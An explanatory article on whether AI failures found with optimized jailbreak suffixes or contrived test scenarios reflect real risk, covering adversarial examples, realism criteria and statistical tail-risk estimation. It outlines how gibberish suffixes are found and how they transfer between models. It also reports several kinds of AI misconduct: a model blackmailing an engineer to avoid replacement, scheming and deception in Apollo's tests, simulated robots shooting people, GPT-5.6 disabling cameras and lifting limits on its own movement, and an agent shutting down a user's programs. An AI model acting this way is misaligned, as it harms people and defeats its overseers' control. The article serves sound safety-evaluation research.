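# Whether AI failures found on unrealistic or optimized inputs count as real risk

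## Two kinds of unrealistic test and the dispute over them

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff and outside testers look for ways the model could cause harm. Some of the best-known failures they have found came from inputs that hardly anyone would send in ordinary use. In one kind of test, a program searches for a string of characters that looks like nonsense but gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In another, testers place the model in an elaborate fictional situation that gives it an opportunity to do harm, a reason to do it and few other options. Some researchers and officials attribute these failures to the test, while others count them as real risks, or at least as facts about the model that milder tests would have missed.

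### The systems and the tests

A language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write an answer, software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, including a lot of material that no company would want its product to repeat. They then add safety training, which typically uses people's judgements of better and worse answers to steer the model away from harmful ones. The model learns to refuse requests such as those for help with a crime. Because safety training only changes probabilities, it makes harmful answers unlikely after most inputs but doesn't rule them out for every input.

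The company that runs an AI service usually puts a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets the model's role and rules, before the user's message. More software can turn the model into an agent, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes as a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight. The software and standing instructions that make this possible are called the scaffold. The scaffold gives the model tools such as an email account or a command line, carries out the actions the model writes down, and feeds the results back as new input.

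An evaluation is a test of a model under set conditions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability, which is what a model can do when asked or led to do it, from propensity, which is its tendency to do something unasked. A model might tend to resist being switched off without knowing which commands would prevent it, or know the commands but never use them unless told to. In red-teaming, the adversarial branch of evaluation, testers try to get past a model's safeguards. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* lists misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning among the methods. None of these tests measures risk directly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that results before release do not reliably predict a system's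 usefulness or risk in the world.

### Gibberish suffixes

A chatbot with safety training will normally refuse to explain how to build a bomb. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) left such requests unchanged but used a program to add a string of tokens at the end. The program searched for tokens that made the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help. A model that has begun this way tends to supply the rest. The added string, a gibberish suffix, is one kind of optimized input, meaning any prompt, or part of one, that an automated search has produced to make a chosen output more likely.

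The strings drew attention because they also worked on models they had not been optimized against. Zou and colleagues ran the search on small open models, whose internals they could inspect, then tried the results on commercial models without that access. Across 388 harmful requests, the success rate against GPT-3.5 was 1.8% with no suffix and 86.6% when they tried several suffixes and counted any success. The rate rose from 8.0% to 46.9% for GPT-4 and from zero to 2.1% for Claude 2. Zou and colleagues pointed out that the GPT-3.5 figure may overstate how well the method works, because one of the small models was trained on ChatGPT's answers and attacks transfer better between related models. All of these systems are now several generations old. Attacks have since become more difficult, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but users can still sometimes get harmful output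 without gibberish by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used the same kind of search to find nonsense prompts that would make four small open models produce any chosen sentence, such as the opening line of an encyclopedia article about a footballer. The prompts were fragile, and removing a single token from one that worked brought the success rate below 20%. Developers had trained all four models to avoid harmful text, but the models produced harmful target sentences more readily than sentences from Wikipedia (81% against 66% for one of them). Cherepanova and Zou took this as a sign that safety training may not extend to inputs so unlike ordinary language. Some of the difference may come from how predictable the target sentences were, since they also found that collections of more predictable sentences were easier targets.

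### The origin in image classifiers

The technique comes from work on programs that label pictures. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network labelled correctly and computed very small pixel changes that made it label them wrongly. One network labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich". This worked for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and a person could hardly see the changes.

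Random changes to an input do much less damage than changes computed to cause errors. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could barely read them, a classifier still identified about half correctly. Computed changes less than a tenth as large reduced the targeted network's accuracy to zero.

Inputs like these soon became known as adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) defined them as examples with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that adding one fixed change to photographs could fool a classifier on most of them. This is the image counterpart of a suffix that works on many requests.

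The closing discussion of the 2013 paper already contains the present dispute. Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network can do well on new images when nearly every one of them lies so close to an image the network gets wrong. They suggested that the bad inputs might resemble the rational numbers, which are those that can be written as fractions. A number picked at random from a line is practically never rational, but every point on the line has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, the bad images could be so improbable that a test set never contains one, even though they lie very close to every image in it. Szegedy and colleagues added that they did not deeply understand how often such inputs appear.

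### Contrived scenarios

The other kind of test contains no nonsense. To learn how an agent behaves when it could do wrong, testers have to give it the chance, and they would rather not do so with real companies and real victims. The situations are therefore nearly all fictional "at least in some sense", as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledged in the system card for Claude Opus 4. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests.)

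One test in that card has become the standard example. Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails from which it could infer that the company would soon replace it with another system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Nobody had told it to, but Anthropic had built the scenario so that the only options were blackmail and accepting replacement. A test of this sort is a contrived scenario. *Why Anthropic's Claude AI tried to "blackmail" engineers?* (Divya, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its later models, since Claude Haiku 4.5, have scored perfectly or almost perfectly on the same tests.

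The suffix and office tests differ in where the harmful intention comes from. A person who adds a gibberish suffix wants something dangerous, and the model fails by complying instead of refusing. In the office test, the agent does something harmful on its own, without anyone asking for anything wrong. People still discuss the two together because in both cases testers chose the input to elicit the failure.

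### Discounting and counting

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, give the careful version of the argument for discounting such results. They accept that the blackmail happened but object to what people infer from it. A scenario that closes off the harmless options and presses models towards the harmful one shows that models can produce such behaviour, but it "tells us relatively little about their propensity", since no one knows whether the models would have done the same in a less contrived setting. They compare the model to an accomplished actor who plays a gangster convincingly on stage. The performance does not show that he wants to break kneecaps, and it is a poor guide to what he will do after the show. Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that the models are safe, and they say they want better experiments because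 they take the risks seriously.

David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, put the position more bluntly in April 2026. In a television interview that Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* recounts, he said that the researchers behind Anthropic's blackmail study had reworked the prompt more than 200 times to get the result, that blackmail was "the only logical result" of the setup, and that a year later nobody had seen the behaviour "in the wild". (In August, Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported that agents in a British safety evaluation had taken unauthorized actions online.)

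The same reasoning applies to gibberish suffixes. If only an algorithmic search finds an input, and the input stops working when one token is removed, the failure may reflect the power of the search more than anything users will encounter.

Zou and colleagues treated failures on optimized strings as real risk, and called their own results "a clear threat that needs to be addressed rigorously". They reasoned that junk text proves little against a program that classifies documents, because junk has no correct category. But in principle, nothing added to a request for bomb-making instructions should make a chatbot provide them, so any addition that does so exposes a failure, however odd it looks. Attackers also search for inputs that work rather than drawing them at random from ordinary use, and Zou and colleagues expected automated search to be faster and more effective than the hand-written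 tricks that most safety training had prepared models for.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, drew a similar practical conclusion about contrived scenarios. Anthropic had hired it to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. In situations where deception was useful, the model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even inside Anthropic. In the system card, Anthropic acknowledged that artificial details, such as toy company names, left the absolute level of risk uncertain, and that most of the tests included an instruction to pursue a goal "at any cost". It still called the increase in this behaviour over the previous model "highly concerning". Anthropic attributed the findings largely to a defect in the early version, which deferred too readily to harmful instructions in system prompts. It believed that the released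 model behaved about as well as other models already in use, although it had not repeated Apollo's tests on it. If that account is right, an unrealistic test pointed to a fault worth fixing.

### Three questions in one dispute

Sacks and Zou could both be right, because they are answering different questions. Sacks's statement that nobody has seen blackmail outside a test is about whether the input will occur. That depends on conditions outside the model, which differ between the two kinds of test. A gibberish suffix requires somebody with a motive and a suitable program, while the office scenario requires no attacker, only circumstances close enough to the invented ones.

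Even if no one will ever send the input, it remains an open question what the failure shows about the model. On the modest reading, the failure is an existence proof, which shows that the behaviour can occur but not how often. On a bolder reading, it is evidence of a latent disposition, a tendency the model has even when nothing triggers it. The comparison with the actor is an argument against the bolder reading, but it has no bearing on whether a user will one day send such an input.

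Evaluators have limited time and an unlimited supply of possible inputs, so they must choose what to look for. They could adopt a realism criterion, a rule that a failure counts, or is worth searching for, only if its input is realistic in some stated sense. Someone who thinks gibberish suffixes are rare might still reject this rule, arguing that searching for rare failures is the only way to find them before an attacker does. Someone who thinks the blackmail result is important might accept it, to learn how the same model behaves in a believable office. Developers are already revising their tests with real use in mind. An Anthropic paper described by Business Standard argues that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real situations, and calls for tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

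## Four meanings of "realistic"

A critic who calls a test unrealistic may mean that its input rarely occurs in use, that a person would find it hard to believe, that the model can tell it is a test, or that nobody could ever send it. An input that is unrealistic in one of these senses is often realistic in the others. "Input" here means everything the model receives before it acts: the system prompt, the conversation so far, tool results, and any images.

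### The four criteria

An input is *frequent* if inputs of its kind make up more than some stated share of the deployment distribution, which is the set of inputs a model receives in use, each weighted by how often it occurs. The definition refers to kinds of input because long inputs hardly ever recur word for word. Probably no real company has ever produced the exact emails of the blackmail test, but agents may well read company email containing somebody's secrets every day. People can therefore dismiss the test by describing it narrowly, or count it by describing it broadly, without getting any facts wrong. A fair description keeps only the features that cause the failure, and testers can identify those features only by changing the scenario piece by piece.

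Evaluators usually get closer to this kind of realism by drawing test inputs from records of use. WildBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), draws on more than a million logged conversations between users and chatbots. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), an audit of ten benchmarks, places WildBench between tests that score single answers and tests that follow an interaction. But logs only cover past use, and chatbot logs reveal little about agents with tools.

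An input is *plausible* if a human reader who sees all of it believes it could have come from real use. This criterion is the easiest to apply because it requires only a reader, and most casual complaints about toy company names or convenient love affairs are based on it. The reader's judgment depends heavily on what they know about how people use these systems.

An input *passes as real* if the model is no more likely to classify it as a test or fiction than it is to classify typical inputs from real use that way. The comparison is necessary because a model can suspect any input, including a real one. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They showed a model two transcripts, one from a simulated test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The "realism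 win rate" is the share of pairs in which the model picks the test, so a test that looked just like real use would score about 50%. Ordinary simulated tests scored 1–14% on the four models they tried, and their best general method for making tests more realistic raised this to 6–26%.

Ahlqvist and colleagues think this measure is probably close to an upper bound on evaluation awareness, because a model that can pick out the test when asked may not consider the possibility otherwise. Counting how often a model says unprompted that it is in a test gives a lower bound. The win rate also depends on which transcripts represent real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues used 20 chat transcripts and a separate set of 20 coding sessions. A long agent session might look odd beside a few chats even if it were real.

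Finally, an input is *reachable* if some person, program or accident could put it before the deployed model, however unlikely that is. This test excludes very little on a public chatbot, because users can type almost anything. It excludes more where the input includes things that users don't control, such as the system prompt or the list of tools. For example, if an experiment puts a model in charge of a payment system that no bank would let it run, the input is unreachable no matter how convincing the transcript looks, though it would become reachable if a bank decided to allow it.

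Anything frequent must also be reachable, since it already happens. No other pair of these criteria is tied together in that way.

### Optimized, out of distribution and contrived

People often use these three words as if they meant "unrealistic", but each describes something else about an input.

An "optimized" input is one found by automated search, regardless of how it looks. The search tends to produce gibberish if it can use any token, but it will produce a well-formed sentence if those are its only options.

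An input is "out of distribution" if inputs like it are rare or absent in a particular body of data, so the term is unclear unless that data is named. Machine-learning researchers usually mean the data a model was trained on, but people in this dispute often mean the inputs it receives in deployment. An input can be rare in one and common in the other. Users frequently ask about news that broke after a model's training ended, which is absent from its training text. Victorian sermons may well be in the training text, but users rarely submit them.

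"Contrived" describes a scenario that makes a harmful act available, tempting and hard to avoid. The office blackmail scenario is contrived, but it is written in ordinary English of a kind common on the internet, and no search program wrote it. The line between contriving and optimizing is not perfectly sharp. If David Sacks is right about how often the researchers reworked their prompt, they kept changing the input by hand until the model misbehaved, which is roughly what a suffix search does automatically.

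Each property can occur without the other two. A customer-service prompt that a program has tuned for politeness may be optimized without being out of distribution or contrived. This morning's news is only outside the training distribution, and the office scenario is only contrived. A gibberish suffix is both optimized and out of distribution, but it isn't contrived, because it doesn't place the model in a situation.

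### Five hard cases

| Input | Frequent | Plausible to a person | Passes as real to the model | Reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gibberish suffix | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| The blackmail office | No | Disputed | Doubtful | Yes, if circumstances line up |
| An agent left overnight in a loop that repeats "keep going" | Yes, among coding agents | Only to those who know the practice | Unknown | Yes |
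| A deployed system prompt that an automated search produced | Yes, on any service that uses one | Depends on the wording | Unknown | Yes |
| A true news event that the model takes for fiction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The suffix fails every criterion except reachability, which it passes because anyone who has the string can paste it into a chat window. It fails on plausibility because nobody would take it for an ordinary request, although a security engineer would find it believable as an attack.

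Readers disagree about whether the office scenario is realistic because each email could be genuine, but together they look too neat. The judgment about how often it would occur applies to the scenario as written and would change if the scenario were described broadly enough. It is doubtful that the scenario passes as real, mainly because models so rarely choose a staged transcript over a real one. The situation could arise without an attacker if a company gave an agent a goal and access to its email, and then had some bad luck.

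Optimized inputs can be common, and the clearest example is a system prompt found by automated search. Some developers have a program try many versions of their system prompt and keep the one that scores best on the task. The winning prompt then precedes every message the service receives, so it can be among the texts a model reads most often. Such prompts can be strange to read, and they may also be unlike anything in the model's safety training.

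The news event meets three of the criteria and fails the fourth, which depends on whether the model believes the input is real. This happened when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. The model accused him of fabricating his evidence and claimed to see giveaways in his screenshots. The conversation was real, but a rule that admitted only inputs the model accepts as real would have excluded it. Models also make the opposite mistake and take staged scenes for real ones. Their judgement of realism helps in interpreting what they do next, but it is a poor test of which inputs actually occur.

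### "Unhinged" configurations

Critics of safety tests complain in particular that the tests put models under extreme pressure and are obviously tests. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President is questioning about a security breach. The overnight agent is part of a broader argument that if evaluators removed all such features, their tests would miss a large part of real use, because people do run models in configurations that deserve the word "unhinged".

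Pressure is the easiest feature to find in real use. Programmers have adopted the Ralph Wiggum loop, in which a short program repeatedly sends a coding agent the same prompt until the agent finishes the task. Versions exist for most of the popular coding agents, and people leave them running unattended overnight. The prompt typically includes an order to continue until the work meets every requirement, and the usual advice is to start without guardrails and add warnings after something goes wrong. These loops make the instruction in Apollo Research's tests to pursue a goal "at any cost" look less artificial. System prompts in ordinary products can also be shrill. One for Google's command-line coding agent used capital letters to stress that following the guidelines on saving tokens was critical.

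Software faults produce stranger inputs than most testers would invent. Gemini models have sometimes got stuck announcing what they are about to do, repeating themselves for thousands of tokens. According to bug reports, this happens in 3–5% of simultaneous requests in some configurations. A model in this state may still be running commands, and what it writes becomes part of its next input. The resulting transcripts are common at that rate, even though a human reader would hardly believe them.

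Well-behaved models can also act recklessly during ordinary work. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while doing coding work inside the company, used an internal tool in an unsupported way. This required switching on a setting whose name included a warning that anyone using it for another purpose would be fired. On another occasion, the model suspected that one program it had started was broken and shut down all the programs the user was running.

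The most dramatic example is also the weakest. An agent that the Chinese company Alibaba was training allegedly opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. A prediction market gave only a 12% chance that anyone would verify the story, and the alleged events happened during training, not deployment.

The argument rebuts anyone who assumes that an odd test resembles nothing that really happens, but it is a weaker defence of any particular test. An overnight loop and the blackmail office both involve pressure and no supervision, but the loop has no affair, threat of replacement or choice between two bad outcomes. A critic could accept every example and still reply that evaluators should test the loop instead of the office. The argument's proponent also concedes that it concerns accidents more than misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its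 developers did not intend), and has no specific route from such behaviour to catastrophe in mind. The proponent's worry is that accidents will do more damage as people give agents more tools and independence.

### An ordinary task and an extraordinary event

A simulation published on 30 November 2026 combines ordinary and invented elements in a single input. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put five models in control of a simulated delivery robot. At each step, the model received a picture from the robot's camera and could use several tools, including a gun. Its only task was to deliver a package. On the way, the robot encountered something the task did not mention.

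In one scene, a protester blocked the warehouse entrance. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then continued the delivery. In a second scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker. Google's Gemini 4 Neon shot at him in 20 of 30 runs. The other three models, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2, shot nobody in any scene.

The Romanian news report *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet* (2026) gives further details of the 450 runs. GPT-5.6 also shot the man attacking the worker in 13 of 30 runs. In the same scene, Fable 5.2 tried to restrain the attacker, Astra 6.2 called for help and continued its delivery, and Opus 5.5 gave up the task and tried to contact the emergency services. In a third scene, where someone sprayed graffiti on the warehouse, no model used violence. But in three runs GPT-5.6 entered a staff-only room, disabled the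 cameras and removed limits on its own movement, none of which the delivery required. When the researchers asked GPT-5.6 to justify shooting the protester, it answered that it had escalated needlessly and should have kept to non-lethal options.

Most parts of this situation resemble events on real streets. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) reports that roughly 5,000 robots make deliveries in the United States, mostly without incident, but people have kicked and overturned them throughout the year. A crowd in Los Angeles surrounded one and beat it, and a man in Miami tried to throw another off a bridge. Robots also run into events unrelated to them. Geo News' *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (2026) describes how a DoorDash robot drove into an armed police operation on 15 June. The police had to ask the company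 to send a technician to remove it. DoorDash said the robot had stopped and waited safely, as it should.

The gun has no such counterpart, because a robot that carries pizza has no use for a gun. So the delivery is frequent and the obstruction is plausible, but the complete input is practically unreachable for now. It would become reachable if someone armed a robot and let a general-purpose model control it.

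However, the scene is less contrived than the office blackmail scenario. The robot had several harmless options, and three of the five models avoided shooting in every run. Sacks objected that blackmail was the only logical result of that setup. The same objection doesn't apply here, because different models produced different results from identical setups.

Whether GPT-5.6 treated the scene as real is harder to determine. In a separate comparison, it shot the man attacking the worker in seven of ten runs when it had only the delivery instruction, and in one of ten when the researchers told it that it was in a simulation. These samples are small, and the rate of 13 in 30 in the main series suggests that seven in ten was high. If the drop was not due to chance, either GPT-5.6 had not fully treated the unlabelled scene as make-believe, or the label made it more careful by signalling that someone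 was watching.

Results from everyday situations are not necessarily representative. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) placed five Claude models in six such situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read a description of a situation, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in it. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues caution that they designed the experiments to bring out failures, so the rates do not reflect the real world. Everyday situations are plausible, and some are reachable, but the evaluators still chose them. Realism also has to be judged on the whole input, because the story was the same in both formats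 and only the camera pictures and controls brought out the failures.

### Which criterion each side relies on

Sacks's remark that nobody has seen blackmail "in the wild" is about frequency. Summerfield and colleagues' argument also depends on frequency, because a propensity is a rate over a range of situations, and a scenario from outside that range is a poor guide to it. They also compare the model to an actor. An actor knows he is on a stage, so the comparison fits only to the extent that the model doesn't take the scenario to be real. If the model were completely convinced by the office scenario, critics could no longer say it was performing, though they could still object that such offices are rare.

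Zou and colleagues rely on reachability. A gibberish suffix almost never turns up by chance, but an attacker can send it on purpose. The defenders of the "unhinged" argument rely on frequency, as Sacks does, but disagree with him about what occurs in deployment. Apollo's advice against releasing an early Claude Opus 4 did not depend directly on any of the four criteria, only on the assumption that whatever made the model deceive people in artificial settings would also operate in other settings.

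Plausibility shapes much of the argument because it is the only criterion a reader can apply just by looking at a transcript, though almost nobody defends it as the right standard when pressed. Anyone who concludes from an implausible transcript that the risk is small still has to show that such inputs are rare and will stay rare as products change. Nor is it enough to show that an input is reachable to conclude that the risk is large, without also showing that a person would want to send it or that circumstances would produce it.

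## From one failure to an estimate of risk

People draw three different conclusions when a test makes a model do something harmful. The most modest is that the model can behave this way on at least one input. Some go further and conclude that the behaviour will occur at some rate once the model is in use, but that rate also depends on how often the model receives such inputs. Others conclude that an attacker could get the same result on purpose, which depends on how hard the input is to find and whether the model's answer would be useful to them.

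### Expected failures

Since the choice of tokens is usually partly random, a model can answer the same input differently each time. Each input therefore has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the behaviour in question when the model answers once. Let N be the number of requests a service receives, p(x) the share of those requests that are input x, and q(x) the elicitation probability of x. Then

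expected failures = N × Σ p(x) q(x)

where Σ means adding up the products for every possible input.

For example, suppose a service receives a billion requests a month, and one in a million is an ordinary question about a certain medicine (p = 10⁻⁶). The model answers this question dangerously one time in a hundred (q = 10⁻²). Each month, about a thousand people ask it and about ten get a dangerous answer. Testers who draw 1,000 requests at random from the same traffic have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing this failure, because their sample has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the question, and the model then has a 1 in 100 chance of answering it dangerously.

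An optimized string might have an elicitation probability of 0.9. Nobody types it by accident, so it adds nothing to the total in ordinary use. If one attacker sends it 1,000 times, it adds about 900 failures, even though the model hasn't changed. A search that finds such a string measures q but not p, and attackers can raise p by sending the string more often.

The total is an average, so it doesn't guarantee a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. That averages one harmful answer a day, but if the answers are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. The total also counts every failure equally, so an estimate of risk would have to weight each failure by the harm it does.

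A random test can find no failures even when the failure rate is high enough to matter at scale. If the true failure rate were 3 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 random requests would still find no failures about one time in twenty. At that rate, a billion requests would produce about three million failures.

### Measuring frequency on real traffic

The most direct way to estimate the total is to draw the test inputs from records of use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer from each and had a new model write a replacement. They used the share of new answers that contained misbehavior as a forecast and compared it with the rate in real traffic after release. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating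 deployment* (2026), the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

Williams and colleagues also tried to forecast from prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulated deployment predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the selected prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. The selected prompts predicted poorly even though they also came from real users, probably because choosing inputs that cause failures discards information about how common those inputs are.

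For GPT-5.4, simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator and present this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2. They attributed the gap mainly to differences between the simulation and the live service.

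OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The dangerous answers about medicine, at one in 100 million requests, would be 500 times rarer than that.

### Forecasting from near misses

Researchers can learn about failures too rare to appear in a test by measuring how close the tested inputs came to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a four-step method for doing this, developed mostly at Anthropic.

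1. Choose a behaviour and draw a small sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will receive later.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability. Asking every query thousands of times is expensive, so in most of their experiments Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one fixed sentence that gave away dangerous information. This takes a single run of the model.
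3. Convert each probability q into a score, −log(−log q), and keep the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. For the most dangerous queries, the points should lie close to a straight line.
4. Fit a line to those ten points and extend it to the share 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment. The score at that point, converted back into a probability, is the forecast for the most dangerous of the n queries.

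A simplified example with two points shows what the straight line implies. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line continues, the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, although none of the 1,000 tested queries had a probability above one in 10,000.

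The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions these values follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, and support the choice partly by analogy with how regularly models improve during training. The better reason to trust the assumption is that it predicted results they could check.

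To check it, they had another model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological questions, then used small samples to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a very wide margin. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

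A model could phrase useful instructions in many ways, so the probability of one fixed sentence is a rough measure of the chance of getting them. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a word that correct instructions would contain. They looked at cases where no query in the small sample succeeded more than half the time, but one in the larger set did. In 75% of these cases, the method predicted that a query in the larger set would succeed that often.

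The method also worked on misaligned choices that no attacker had requested. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended situations.

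### Inputs outside the sample

These forecasts all depend on the test queries and the later queries coming from the same distribution. The fitted line describes the most dangerous queries from that distribution. Ordinary questions about chemicals practically never end in a gibberish suffix, so a larger sample of them wouldn't contain one. Extending the line to a billion queries therefore doesn't show what a suffix would do. The same problem arises if a company gives the model a new tool and people start sending it new kinds of requests as a result.

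Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and they did not test the method against adapted queries. They describe optimization as another way to look for rare behaviour, but one that makes different errors. A search may find cases too rare to ever come up, or it may cover the wrong kinds of input and miss cases that matter.

Artificial methods can still measure frequency if researchers track how much they have changed the probabilities. Angell and colleagues altered models internally so that they gave harmful answers more often. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers, and it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model directly. An ordinary search for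 a gibberish suffix doesn't produce these weights, so researchers can't use its success to estimate how often the model fails in use.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, make the same criticism of automated red-teaming in general. Their alternative starts with a mathematically defined distribution over prompts. They keep the prompts that produce behaviour bad enough to pass a threshold, generate more like them, and repeat with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of four successive thresholds, the final set has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the starting distribution. They measured how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers, which wastes computing power, and found that the probabilities depended heavily on the starting distribution. They therefore present their figures as a way to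 compare models under fixed conditions, and warn against reading them as deployment rates.

### What an attacker could obtain

Someone who wants a single harmful answer can keep asking, so the answer doesn't need to be common. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With the string that works 90% of the time, two attempts give a 99% chance. An input that works 1% of the time needs about 460 attempts to reach the same chance, which a program can easily make. A low elicitation probability therefore protects much better against accidents than against someone who keeps trying.

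Angell and colleagues measured how repeating a harmful request affects the chance of getting a harmful answer from five small open models. They used 313 requests with no suffix or other trick. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sent each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

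Rewording a request can also change the probability of failure, even when nobody is searching for a weakness. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. One request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender had an estimated elicitation probability of 5 in a trillion on Phi-4, a Microsoft model. The most effective paraphrase raised it to about 1 in 700. So a test of one wording is weak evidence about similar requests, and both users and attackers will try other wordings.

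A model that agrees to help with a weapon may give instructions that don't work, and an attacker who samples thousands of answers has to recognize the right one. To estimate what attackers would gain, evaluators also have to test how capable the model is once it complies. This matters less for the office blackmail scenario, which involves no attacker.

### What the failure shows about the model

A failure can also be a sign of a latent disposition. How strong a sign it is depends on how much more often the test succeeds on models that have the suspected tendency than on models that don't. This comparison is called the likelihood ratio:

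likelihood ratio = P(failure if the model has the tendency) / P(failure if it does not)

Multiplying the odds that the model has the tendency, as estimated before the test, by this ratio gives the odds after it. If a search succeeds equally often on models with the tendency and models without it, the ratio is 1 and a success should leave the odds unchanged. Some searches succeed on almost every model, so their ratio is close to 1.

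Suppose instead that the test produces a failure in 90% of models with the tendency and 10% of those without it, and that 100 models out of 1,000 have it. The test then produces a failure in 90 of those 100, and also in 90 of the other 900. Half of the models that fail have the tendency, so a failure raises the probability that a model has it from 10% to 50%. If the test finds no failure, the probability falls to about 1%.

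Repeated attempts weaken this evidence if testers report only the one that worked. This is one way to understand David Sacks's complaint that researchers reworked the blackmail prompt more than 200 times. Suppose a model with a tendency to blackmail has a 9% chance of failing any one scenario, and a model without it has a 1% chance. A failure on a single scenario then has a likelihood ratio of 9. But if testers try 200 independent scenarios on a model and report only that at least one succeeded, nearly every model with the tendency will fail, and so will about 87% of the others. The probability that the model has the tendency then rises from 10% to just 11%. Reporting every attempt would solve much of the problem, since a model with the tendency should fail about 18 of the 200 scenarios and a model without it about two.

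These rates are hard to estimate for real models because researchers seldom know which models have the tendency. They can train some models to have it and compare them with others, but a tendency created this way may differ from one that arises on its own.

None of this requires the test to look like ordinary use. Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, illustrates why with a wet motorway, where the water could have come from rain or from someone washing the road. Wet streets in a nearby town resemble the motorway, but either explanation could account for them. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree look nothing like a motorway, yet they fit rain much better than washing. Chow concludes that making an experiment resemble the original phenomenon can make it worse at deciding between explanations. The example doesn't make strangeness an advantage, though, since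 the leaves are good evidence only because washing a road would rarely wet them.

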